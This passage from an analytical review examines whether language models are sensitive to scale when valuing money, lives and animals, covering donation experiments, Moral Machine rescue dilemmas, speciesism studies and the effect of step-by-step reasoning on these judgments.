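Five of the nine models followed expected value closely, taking at least 94 per cent of the better gambles and at most 10 per cent of the worse ones. They could not have done so by following their own ratings. Take an even chance of winning £12, which is worth £6 on average, and suppose that winning nothing has a value of zero. With Kimi's exponent of 0.2, a sure win of £x is as good as the gamble when

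x^0.2 = ½ × 12^0.2, so x = 12 ÷ 2⁵ = £0.375.

A model that maximised these ratings would take a guaranteed 40p over an even chance of £12. It would reject nearly every gamble when the alternative was a smaller but certain win, so it could not match Kimi's score of 94.3 per cent.

Marks and Vollberg tested the connection more formally by predicting each model's choices from its own rating curve. When GPT-5 nano had rated each amount alone, its ratings predicted 82 per cent of its choices correctly, compared with 95 per cent for the best prediction based on the money itself. When it had rated the full list together, the figures were 90 per cent for the ratings and 91 per cent for the money. But the full-list ratings matched the amounts so closely that the two methods were bound to make almost the same predictions.

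The steepness of a model's ratings is also a poor guide to how well it chooses. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest exponent for losses, yet it turned down about two thirds of the better gambles. GPT-5 nano's ratings were flatter, but its choices were almost perfect.

The gap between the models' flat ratings and their good choices could be another difference between separate and joint evaluation, since every choice includes a comparison and an isolated rating does not. Marks and Vollberg therefore reject the conclusion that the models keep their feelings about money separate from their decisions.

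Including earlier answers in the prompt did not always improve the choices. Kimi took the better gamble only 73.9 per cent of the time when it could see its previous answers. In that condition, predictions based on its own ratings did better than predictions that assumed a single attitude to money for all 30 runs, but predictions that allowed each run its own attitude did better still. Kimi's willingness to gamble may just have varied between runs, so the success of the ratings-based predictions does not necessarily mean that it was consulting its ratings.

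A flat rating is therefore weak evidence of what a model would give up for a larger quantity. GPT-5 nano's ratings rise less than twofold while the money rises sixtyfold, yet it almost never picks the option that is worth less on average. Its choices are not clear evidence of its values either, because the model can work them out with the same simple arithmetic as the list of ratings. An isolated rating is more informative about tasks in which a model judges one case at a time. If a charity asked a model to score grant applications in separate prompts and funded those with the highest scores, it could easily pass over a project that helps 60 times as many people in favour of one with a slightly more appealing description.

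### One described child beside millions

Showing cases side by side does not guarantee that the larger group receives more. Experiment 4 in Raiyan's donation study, with 3,903 answers, presented a description of a child, statistics about millions of people short of food, or both. The average gift out of $5 was $2.94 for the child alone, $2.78 for the statistics alone and $2.85 for both together. The gift for the child alone was 0.14 standard deviations higher than for the statistics alone and 0.07 higher than for both together. Raiyan interprets the smaller gap as a halving of the identifiable victim effect.

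However, the two gaps measure different things. The combined average is close to the midpoint of the other two, so its distance from the child's average must be about half of the full difference. Models that averaged their reactions to the child and the statistics would have produced the same result. The original advantage also shrank from 33 cents at temperature 0 to 10 cents at 0.7, where it was not statistically significant.

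In the combined prompt, the models also had to divide $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis and themselves. On average they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. These amounts add up to $5.06, an excess Raiyan attributes to rounding, though rounding could explain only a cent or two. Most models favoured Rokia. Her lead of $1.19 over the fund was more than seven times the 16-cent gap between the separate gifts, so on this measure presenting the two together increased her advantage.

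When a fixed budget is split between two causes, a small preference can produce a large difference in donations. Someone who thought Rokia's case only slightly stronger could reasonably give her everything. The split therefore shows that the models still preferred her when they saw both causes, but not that their preference became stronger. Kogut and Ritov found that people's preference for a single victim over a group reversed when they judged the two together. The models' average preference did not reverse, but Raiyan compared a described child with a statistical crisis, not with a group described in the same detail.

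The comparison did not give the models a clear reason to favour the millions either, since the size of the crisis again did not affect what $5 could buy. The result is mainly about how a story influences the models when a large number appears beside it.

### The missing test with lives and animals

No published study appears to have asked models to rate the same numbers of lives or animals alone and then together. The results for money suggest that ratings would differ less between numbers when the model sees one number at a time, but this may not hold for lives or animals. In a list that includes saving 10,000 people, a proportional scale would put saving ten people close to zero. A model trained to treat every death as serious might not give so low a rating, even if it would give 0 to a win of 20p.

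The response scale would also need to change. On a scale that ends at 50, proportional ratings for saving 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds would be 0.5, 5 and 50, but Marks and Vollberg's list prompt allowed only whole numbers, which rules out 0.5. They suggest repeating their experiment with a wider or unlimited scale, and with a scale whose end points are tied to stated outcomes. In the second version, the prompt would define what a rating of 50 means even if it gave only one amount.

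An experimenter could separate valuation from arithmetic by adding a list in which the changing number should make no difference, such as the refugee question with camps of 11,000, 50,000 and 250,000 people. If a model's ratings rose in step with camp size, it would probably be scaling them to whatever numbers were in the list.

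## Choosing between smaller and larger groups of people and animals

In a rescue dilemma, a model chooses which of two groups to save and lets the other die. The prompt gives the size of both groups, so the model can compare them without naming a price or using a rating scale. Its choices show how often it saves the larger group. They can also show whether it does so more often when that group has many more people than when it has only one more, which is closer to a test of scope sensitivity.

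### Self-driving cars with failed brakes

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. People in 233 countries made 40 million decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can carry on or swerve, and someone dies either way. For example, carrying on might kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, while swerving into a concrete barrier would kill the man, woman and boy in the car.

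*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned these scenarios into text for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. A program generated 50,000 random scenarios, but GPT-4 was given only 10,000 of them because of the cost. The scenarios mainly contrasted more and fewer characters, people and pets, young and old, women and men, fit and unfit, and high and low social status. The program also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The models answered "Case 1" or "Case 2".

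About 8,300 of the scenarios set a larger group against a smaller one. Takemoto measured the effect of group size as the probability that the model saves a group when it is the larger one, minus the probability when it is the smaller one. Random assignment makes the other features balance out on average. If the model saves the larger group in a share p of these dilemmas, the effect is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

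The effect is 1 for a model that always saves the larger group and 0 for one that ignores the numbers. An effect of 0.6 means the model saves the larger group 80 per cent of the time.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models. The last column of the table shows its figures as approximate shares, calculated with the formula above.

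| Respondent | Effect of group size | Saves the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | −0.4 | 30% |
| PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | 35% |
| Other Llama models | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60–95% |
| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70–90% |
| People | 0.6 or 0.7 | 80–85% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 | above 90% |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | above 95% |
| o1-mini | about 1.0 | nearly 100% |

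Ahmad and Takemoto give the human figure as 0.6 in some places and 0.7 in others, but with either figure, several of the larger models clearly save the larger group more often than people do. Someone who values every life equally would always save more people if nothing else distinguished the groups, so by that standard GPT-4 and o1-mini do better than people. Ahmad and Takemoto instead describe the models' tendency as an extreme emphasis on the number of lives saved.

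PaLM 2's preference for smaller groups may come from misreading the question, since it often justified saving the smaller group by claiming that fewer people would die.

Other features of a scenario can matter as much as group size. In GPT-4o's answers, whether pedestrians were crossing legally had an effect of 0.8, slightly more than the 0.7 for group size. In people's answers, the effect of legality was only 0.3 or 0.4.

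The newest of these studies, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), is less informative about group size because it combines nine effects into one distance from the human averages. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations, including DeepSeek V3.2, and found that a tenfold increase in a model's size reduced that distance by about 21 per cent. But a smaller distance does not mean a stronger response to numbers. If the human effect of group size is 0.65, models with effects of 0.3 and 1.0 are equally far from it, although the first saves the larger group 65 per cent of the time and the second always does.

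### The principle and the choice

A model that saves the larger group in these dilemmas may still reject the principle of sacrificing some people to save more. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models how much they agreed with statements from a psychological scale of utilitarian beliefs. One statement is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more people are saved overall. Ordinary people's agreement with statements like this one averaged 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 11 models that answered such statements consistently, nine agreed significantly less than people did.

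The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Takemoto had also tested, averaged 2.04. GPT-4 may respond differently when choosing which of two groups an out-of-control car will hit than when rating its approval of deliberate harm. The formats also differed, since Marraffini and colleagues let the models reason before answering. Their ratings don't test scope sensitivity, because none of the statements varies the number of people. They are also a poor guide to what GPT-4 does when it has to pick a group.

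### New labels and rewordings

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found a flaw in Takemoto's scenarios. The answer "Case 1" saved the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 dilemmas, or 75 per cent. A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of the question, would therefore appear to favour larger groups, with an effect of 0.5, while one that always answered "Case 2" would score −0.5.

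This casts doubt on the negative scores in the table, because Ahmad and Takemoto say they followed the earlier method for generating scenarios. A preference for answering "Case 2" could produce scores of −0.3 or −0.4, but not GPT-4's score of over 0.9, since such a preference adds at most 0.5.

Oh and Demberg balanced the order and then reworded the prompts without changing the dilemmas. They:

- replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)"
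- swapped the labels, or swapped the two descriptions
- put different separators between the instructions and the cases
- turned the final instruction into a question
- asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving"
- told the model never to start its answer with "I", to discourage refusals.

Combining these changes with the two sets of labels gave 16 versions of each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four open models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6 per cent of dilemmas. The other three models did so in 0 to 1.3 per cent. But these dilemmas mix several considerations, so a model could be unreliable about age or fitness and still be reliable about numbers.

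To check this, Oh and Demberg selected 1,006 dilemmas in which group size was the main difference. For each rewording, they compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to the reworded prompt under two sets of labels, and counted the dilemma as flipped unless all three matched.

| Model | Average flipped when group size differs |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.4% |
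| Mistral 7B | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% |

Three random answers to a two-option question all match only a quarter of the time, so guessing should give a flip rate of 75 per cent. Oh and Demberg treat a rate near 50 per cent as a sign of guessing, which would be right for two answers. Llama 2's rate is close to 75 per cent. Llama 3 8B does better than guessing, although its answers are still very unstable.

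Nearly half of Llama 3.1 70B's flips came from one unusual format, which put the option labelled 2 or B before the option labelled 1 or A. That format flipped the model's choice in 73 per cent of the dilemmas. The other six rewordings each flipped between 10 and 21 per cent, averaging about 14 per cent. By comparison, the average over all seven rewordings was 70 per cent for choices between men and women and 59 per cent for choices between young and old.

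The preference for saving more lives survived most rewordings in the largest model but largely disappeared in the smallest. Oh and Demberg conclude that models cannot reason reliably about moral dilemmas. That may be true of dilemmas that combine several considerations, but their results for group size alone support a weaker conclusion. They did not test the rewordings on GPT-4, which had one of the strongest preferences for larger groups.

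### From one extra person to many

A model that values saving four extra people more than saving one should choose the larger group more often when the difference is four, and its answers should flip less often. Takemoto plots a separate effect for each number of extra characters but discusses group size as a single preference. Oh and Demberg's flip rates also combine all differences in group size.

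A breakdown by difference would still combine choices with different ratios, such as two people against one and five against four. A model might respond to the difference or to the ratio. The table shows how often two imaginary models would save the larger group. Each extra life adds 0.7 to the first model's utility. The second model has logarithmic utility with a slope of 1. The combined noise in each choice is 1, as in the earlier examples.

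| Groups | Each life adds the same amount | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 76% | 76% |
| 4 or 5 | 76% | 59% |
| 1 or 5 | over 99% | 95% |
| 100 or 101 | 76% | 50% |
| 100 or 200 | nearly 100% | 76% |

Both models save the larger group more often when choosing between five people and one than between two and one, so a preference that strengthens with the difference in group size does not rule out scope insensitivity. The models are much easier to tell apart with groups of a hundred or more, but the Moral Machine uses groups of no more than five. Even with larger groups, apparent scope insensitivity could come from a model that values lives equally but reads numbers imprecisely.

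If a model always saves the larger group, its choices don't show how much more it values that group. For example, o1-mini's nearly perfect score could mean that it values five lives five times as much as one, or only slightly more.

One remedy is to give the model a reason not to save the larger group. Suppose a model is reluctant to make the car swerve. It will not swerve to save two people at the expense of one, but it will swerve to save five at the expense of one. Its reluctance is then worth between one and four lives. If it values every life equally, it should also swerve to save 105 people at the expense of 101, because the net gain is again four lives. A model with logarithmic utility would probably not swerve, since 105 is only 4 per cent more than 101.

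### One person or a hundred dogs

The models tested on Moral Machine dilemmas also preferred people to pets, often more strongly than human participants did. GPT-4's effect for species was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the participants. But these effects do not show how many pets, if any, would outweigh one person.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, a set of dilemmas that vary the number of animals at risk. Wilks and colleagues had used the same dilemmas with people in 2021. Two boats are sinking, none of the passengers can swim, and there is time to rescue only one boat. One boat carries a person, and the other carries 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs, or the same numbers of pigs. Other versions reverse the numbers, with many people and only one animal at risk. Respondents could choose either boat or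 say that they couldn't decide, and each model answered every question 50 times.

The models nearly always saved one person over the animals, even when there were 100. All seven favoured people more strongly than the 224 American adults in the earlier study did, and much more strongly than the 249 children aged five to nine.

The score behind this comparison gives more weight to choices that involve more animals. A dilemma with N animals counts for log₂(2N), which is 1 for one animal, 2 for two, 4.3 for ten and 7.6 for a hundred. A respondent who always saves the person gets the maximum score of 14.96, the sum of these weights. About half of the maximum comes from the dilemma with 100 animals, where the models differed from someone who starts to favour the animals once there are enough of them.

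Despite this strong preference for human lives, most of the models showed less prejudice against animals than people did on a questionnaire with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". Their averages ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.6 for people. However, Jotautaitė and colleagues caution that the models had probably encountered these published surveys in training.

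### A fixed priority for people

Someone may believe on moral grounds that a person should never be left to drown to save dogs, however many there are. They may still think that saving 100 dogs is a hundred times as good as saving one. In the boat dilemmas, they give the same answers as someone who barely notices the number of dogs.

There are also reasons other than species to favour a person. Jotautaitė and colleagues mention humans' greater cognitive capacities, longer lives and duties to dependants. Some of these reasons weaken as the number of animals rises. If the person has 40 years left and each dog has five, the person's longer remaining life is a good reason to choose them over one dog, but 100 dogs have 500 years left between them. Anyone who still chooses the person must value a year of human life at more than 12 times a year of a dog's life, or have another reason.

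A respondent could also value dogs in proportion to their number but give each one a low value. The table compares this proportional valuation with a logarithmic one, with the value of one human life set to 1.

| Dogs | Each dog worth 0.001 | Worth 0.01 × (1 + ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.15 |

Both respondents save the person rather than 100 dogs, as does someone with a fixed priority for people. With 10,000 dogs, the first respondent saves the dogs. The second would do so only with about 10⁴³ dogs, so in practice always saves the person. Testing a model with thousands or millions of animals could therefore reveal that it gives them a low but proportional value. If the model still saved the person, it could have either a fixed priority for people or a scope-insensitive valuation.

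Exchange rates would not show whether a model would ever sacrifice a person for enough animals either. Mazeika and colleagues list animal species among the goods their method can compare, and suggest a goat as a possible unit, but the results they discuss concern human lives and the wellbeing of particular people and AIs. Their fitted logarithmic curve rises without limit, so it always gives a finite exchange rate, even for a model that would never sacrifice a person for goats. If one person had a utility 5 higher than one goat, and the goats' curve had a slope of 0.3, one person would be worth about 17 million goats (exp(5 ÷ 0.3)). That figure would not show that the model would accept the trade, because it could come entirely from choices involving far fewer goats.

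### Leaving people out of the dilemma

The most direct way to distinguish scope insensitivity from a fixed priority for people is to ask a model to choose between different numbers of the same animal. A priority for people has no bearing on a choice between saving 10 dogs and saving 1,000, so a model that is indifferent between them is insensitive to scope.

As with human lives, a gamble would reveal more about how a model values dogs than a choice to save 1,000 rather than 10. The model could either save 200 dogs for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000. A proportional valuation favours the gamble, which saves 505 dogs on average. A logarithmic valuation favours saving the 200, because it treats the gamble as equal to saving 100 for certain. A model could also take the gamble because it has calculated the average, so the test is better at detecting a logarithmic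 valuation than at proving a proportional one.

Another test could show whether the priority for people is fixed. The person could face a one-in-a-million risk of death instead of certain death, while a million dogs would drown without help. Someone with a fixed priority would still protect the person. Anyone who would save the dogs values human life very highly, but not without limit.

Other answers from the same seven models suggest that they do not always favour humans over animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues described one human and one chimpanzee dying of the same disease, with enough medicine for only one. When the two had the same cognitive capacity, all seven models chose the middle of the scale, meaning that it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee. On average, the 296 people who had answered these questions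 in an earlier study favoured the human in every case.

The models may therefore prioritise greater mental capacity, and treat people as having it and dogs and pigs as lacking it. However, the prompts drew attention to capacity, and Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that models might respond the same way to any characteristic a prompt emphasised.

The chimpanzee question could also test scope sensitivity if it compared one human with a hundred equally capable chimpanzees. A model that is indifferent between one human and one such chimpanzee has no evident reason to remain indifferent when there are a hundred. If it still chose the middle of the scale, neither a priority for humans nor one for greater mental capacity could explain the answer.

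## What reasoning changes

If scope insensitivity comes from quick impressions, a chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) should reduce or remove it. Asked what a programme to feed hungry children is worth, a model might value feeding one child at $50, then multiply by 3,000 or by 3 million. Answers calculated this way have an elasticity of 1.

Multiplying a value per life by the number of lives guarantees proportional answers only if the model uses the same value each time. In separate chats, it might value a bird at $50 when 2,000 are dying and at 50 cents when 200,000 are, giving a total of $100,000 both times. Sometimes reasoning should also lead a model to the same answer regardless of how many people are affected, as when it decides how much of $5 to give to famine relief.

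### Prices with and without reasoning

A direct test would ask the same model to value the same quantities with and without reasoning, and compare how steeply its valuations rise as the quantities increase. No published study of lives, animals or goods appears to have done this. The informal GPT-3.5 test came closest, and the model's answers were about as flat with reasoning as without it.

Some studies report how reasoning changes a single price. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as an assistant deciding whether its user should accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting longer for an appointment. They varied the offer from 10 cents to €1,000 and defined the price as the sum at which a model accepts half the time. For an hour's wait, the average price was €4.56 when the models could answer only yes or no, and €2.80 when they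 had to reason first.

About 70 per cent of that fall came from one model, Mixtral 8x22B, whose price dropped from €7.95 to €0.55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price fell only slightly, from €11.09 to €10.50. A lower price for one length of wait also isn't enough to calculate an elasticity. If reasoning cut the price of every wait by 40 per cent, the elasticity would stay the same.

Testing a second length of wait with reasoning would have been useful, because at least one of these models seems to respond very weakly to time. Without reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B required €0.96 to wait an hour but would wait up to five hours for about €1, an elasticity close to 0. It may accept any offer of about a euro. With reasoning, it required €0.92 to wait an hour, which suggests the same rule, but only its price for five hours could confirm that.

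### Saving the larger group

The best evidence that reasoning makes models give more weight to the number of lives at stake comes from rescue dilemmas. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The two groups differed in size in half of them. The researchers told dozens of models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then explain. On average, the models saved the larger group 64.1 per cent of the time when they decided first and 79.2 per cent when they reasoned first.

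The comparison is fairly well controlled because both versions present the same dilemmas and ask for reasons. In a random utility model, the increase means the typical utility gap between the groups grew from about 0.36 to 0.81 times the noise. Reasoning could have this effect by making extra lives count for more, or just by making choices less random.

Reasoning could also make features other than the number of lives count for less. The people in the dilemmas differed in age, gender, fitness or social status, so a model might have to choose between one doctor and five criminals. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide before reasoning rely more on learned associations with such features. If reasoning weakens those associations, a model will save the larger group more often even if it values each extra life no more than before.

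They also compared six reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, with the most similar ordinary models. The ordinary models were told to reason first, so the comparison tests what the training adds. The reasoning model saved the larger group more often in all six pairs. The biggest difference was between Llama 3.1 8B, which saved the larger group 58 per cent of the time, and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which did so 87 per cent of the time. Two of the pairs each compared a Qwen 3 model with its thinking mode off and on. Thinking raised the share from 92 to 94 per cent in one pair and from 95 to 100 per cent in the other.

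No group had more than five members, and the published figures combine all differences in size. These figures show that reasoning makes models more likely to prefer the larger group, but not whether it increases the value they place on five lives relative to two.

### Exchange rates closer to one

The same difficulty applies to Mazeika's remark that exchange rates between groups moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned first. He said the team would soon add these results to *Utility Engineering*, but no figures appear to have been published, so it is unclear which models and goods the claim covers or how large the change was. He did not claim that the differences between groups disappear in reasoning models, although some readers concluded this.

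Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that the models became more sensitive to the number of lives. When two groups' curves have the same slope, the exchange rate depends on the utility gap between the groups divided by that slope. The rate can approach 1 because the gap shrinks, the slope rises, or both shrink but the gap shrinks faster. The table starts with an invented model whose exchange rate is 10 and shows three ways reasoning could lower it to 1.5. The combined noise in each choice is again 1.

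| Effect of reasoning | Slope | Gap | Exchange rate | Chooses ten lives over one in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.20 | 0.46 | 10 | 68% |
| Weaker preference between groups | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 68% |
| Stronger response to number | 1.14 | 0.46 | 1.5 | over 99% |
| Both weaker | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 55% |

In the last row, reasoning has made the model less sensitive to number, although its exchange rate looks much fairer. This could easily happen if a model reasons that it should not rank people by nationality, declines to compare the options further and picks a letter more or less at random. Another model might reason that all lives count equally and then choose whichever option saves more people. Both would have exchange rates near 1, but only the second would be responding to the numbers.

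Even the second model's utilities would not have to rise in proportion to the number of lives. The curve in the third row is steeper than the one in the first, but it is still logarithmic.

### One described child after step-by-step reasoning

Most of the other evidence is about the identifiable victim effect. In Experiment 6 of his donation study, with 8,238 answers, Raiyan described either one hungry child or a food crisis affecting millions. He gave the models one of three instructions to think step by step, or none. In the standard instruction, he told them to think about the situation, the donation's impact, how many people could be helped and the most effective use of the money. In the empathetic version, he asked about the victims' feelings and daily lives, and in the utilitarian version, he asked about lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

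He measured the effect with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average gift to the described child − average gift to the statistical victims) ÷ s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much gifts vary within each of the two conditions. Without an instruction to reason, the averages were $3.00 and $2.83. The difference is 17 cents and s was about $1.13, so d is 0.15. A positive d means that the described child received more.

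| Instruction | Described child | Statistical victims | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction raised gifts to the child and left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged. Raiyan had expected the opposite, since deliberation makes people give less to a described victim. The utilitarian instruction removed the effect (the remaining 8 cents are not statistically significant) by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents and gifts to the child by only 15 cents.

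The pooled figures average over very different responses. Under the standard instruction, d was 6.37 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, which gave the child the full $5 almost every time. Its gifts hardly varied, so s was tiny, which made d very large. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, clearly favoured the statistical victims, with a d of −1.10. Granite treated both alike.

Raiyan's explanation is that step-by-step reasoning lets sympathy build up, as each sentence a model writes about the child reinforces the last. He acknowledges that he did not check this against the models' reasoning. His results also count against it, since the empathetic instruction asked for this kind of writing but produced a smaller gap than the standard instruction, because it raised gifts to the statistical victims as well.

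The answer format is another problem for this explanation, because it put the donation on the first line and the reasoning on the last. Unless a model reasoned before starting its formatted answer, it gave a sum before writing the reasoning that was supposed to influence it. The differences between the rows may therefore come more from what the instructions mentioned than from any reasoning that followed.

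Under utilitarian instructions, the models gave about $3.20 whether the prompt described one child or millions of people, as a completely scope-insensitive donor would. That is defensible for a $5 gift, but it does not show that the models became sensitive to quantity. Raiyan did not use these instructions in Experiment 7, where gifts fell as the number of children rose from one to three million, so the results do not show whether utilitarian reasoning stops the fall.

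### Arithmetic, warnings and reasoning models

In Experiment 5, the models did a short exercise before deciding how much to give. Some solved five arithmetic problems, such as finding the average speed of a train. Others gave one word for how they felt about things like babies and home. The average gift to the described child was $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the feelings exercise, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed. The identifiable victim effect was d = 0.08 after the arithmetic and d = 0.51 after the feelings exercise.

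Raiyan calls this an 84 per cent reduction, but the comparison is with models that had just been asked about their feelings, because he had no group that skipped the exercises. In his other experiments on the food crisis, d was between about 0.14 and 0.35 for models that received no exercise, warning or instruction to reason. Compared with those, the arithmetic probably reduced the effect somewhat and the feelings exercise increased it. The arithmetic was also unrelated to the donation, so it may have put the models into a more calculating style, but it did not involve working out what their money would achieve.

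Experiment 2 tested whether explaining the bias reduces it. Some prompts included a paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with the example of "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas and attracted over $700,000 in donations. The explanation left gifts to the described child unchanged but cut gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents, so the gap widened from 36 to 54 cents. A summary table in the paper instead lists a fall in effect size (d) from 0.35 to 0.19, but 0.19 appears to be the size of the drop in gifts to the statistical victims, not the new size of the effect.

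Raiyan likens this to the human result, but people who learned about the bias gave less to the identified victim, whereas the models gave less to everyone else. When asked about the effect, the models recognised and defined it 94.5 per cent of the time. A possible reason for the difference is that the prompt told them to answer as a person would, and then said that statistics seldom move people. A model that followed the instruction and accepted the claim would give less to the statistical victims.

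Telling the models to be rational had little more effect than describing the bias to them. In Experiment 3, one prompt called favouring identifiable victims irrational and told the model to be consistent and give where the money does most good. The identifiable victim effect had a d of 0.27 with this prompt, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 with two prompts that only described the bias, and the differences were not statistically significant.

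Experiment 1 compared the models without any of these interventions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave an average of $2.80 to the described child and $3.10 to the statistical victims (d = −0.43). DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose relative, gave $4.32 to the child and $3.61 to the statistical victims (d = 0.75). GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to the child and $3.95 to the statistical victims, a larger effect in the same direction as DeepSeek-R1's (d = −0.85). Raiyan concludes that models specialised for reasoning reverse the effect.

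Reasoning does not reliably shift a model's preference from the child to the statistical victims. DeepSeek-R1 gave less than DeepSeek-V3 to both the child and the millions of statistical victims, and it favoured the statistical victims only because it cut the child's gift by more. The preference also depends on temperature. GPT-5.2 strongly favoured the statistical victims at 0.7 but favoured the child at 0, where DeepSeek-R1 treated the two alike. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also trained to reason before answering, had one of the strongest preferences for the child in the study (d = 1.55).

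### Whether the stated reasons drive the choice

If reasoning changes a valuation because of what the model writes, the reasons it gives should influence its choice. Samway and colleagues had a second model sort the reasons given in their dilemmas into 16 kinds, including saving the most lives, protecting the vulnerable and obeying the law. The second model's labels matched human ones fairly well, with a score of 0.82 where 1 is perfect agreement.

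The models that most often mentioned the number of lives before deciding also most often saved the larger group. For most kinds of reason, the link with choices was much weaker when the model explained itself after deciding. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning written before a decision more faithfully reflects how the model decides, but they say they cannot establish causation.

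The link between mentioning numbers and saving the larger group could have another explanation. The comparison is between models, and a model with a strong preference for larger groups will mention numbers when it discusses the options, even if it would have made the same choice without writing anything. To test this, an experimenter could remove the sentences about numbers from a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether it still saves the larger group.

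Whether a model's reasoning appeals more to duties or to outcomes is a poor guide to its choices, and its explanation can make it sound more concerned with numbers than those choices were. Samway and colleagues scored reasoning from −1 (based entirely on duties and rules) to 1 (based entirely on outcomes). The models talked more about outcomes when they explained a choice they had already made, with an average score of 0.23, than when they reasoned before deciding, with an average of 0.05. Yet they were less likely to save the larger group when they decided first and explained afterwards.

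### Context effects that survive thinking

A model whose valuations depend on the quantity at stake should also give the same valuations when irrelevant details change. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested this by having models choose between a standard and a more expensive version of everyday products. It added context that didn't change the products or prices, such as that the buyer was paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account, or saw the purchase as a treat. All 12 models chose the expensive version more often when the context was associated with pleasure than when it was associated with practical needs.

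Turning on thinking did not reduce the effect of context on choices in any of the four Qwen 3 models tested, and it significantly increased the effect in the 8B and 14B versions. These are small open models choosing consumer goods, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to choices about lives. But it contradicts the general claim that longer deliberation makes a model's choices less dependent on how the options are presented.

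The experiment by Sun and colleagues was close to the missing scope test. They raised the price of the expensive version in ten steps, up to double, and estimated how strongly each model's choices responded. For the thinking models, they report how context changed that response but not whether thinking made it stronger overall.

Other studies of reasoning have had mixed results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that chain of thought made models 10 to 14 per cent less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical context in a prompt, but more sensitive to risk. Responding less to context is an improvement only if the context should not affect the answer, which is true of an irrelevant gift card but not of the number of people affected.

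*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that raising three open models from their lowest to their highest level of reasoning only slightly reduced how much their scores for texts depended on the rating scale. In one of them, Qwen3.8 27B, though, the share of texts that moved into a different category when the scale's range changed rose from 19.1 to 22.0 per cent.

### Asking for the right calculation

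Reasoning seems to help most when the prompt directs it at the comparison that matters. In the consumer experiment, one kind of context told the model to focus either on how the product would improve the user's experience or on practical tradeoffs. With thinking on, all four Qwen models gave more weight to quality and less to price when told to focus on the experience, as the theory of human choice predicts. With thinking off, not all of them did. For less explicit kinds of context, the effects of thinking were inconsistent, and it did not help the models work out for themselves which details to ignore.

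The donation results fit this pattern. The preference for the described child disappeared only under the utilitarian instruction, which was also the only one that told the models to think about how many lives each dollar saves. Telling them to give where the money does most good, without also asking them to consider cost-effectiveness, did not remove the preference. In the rescue dilemmas, however, general reasoning was enough to make the models save the larger group more often. Those questions include both numbers, so a model only has to compare them, whereas to value a programme it has to assign a value to each life and then multiply.

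Raiyan recommends that organisations using models to allocate aid tell the models to reason about impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness. He did not test this exact wording. The standard instruction, which produced the largest gap in favour of the described child, also mentioned how many people could be helped and the most effective use of the money, so a prompt that only mentions numbers may not be enough.

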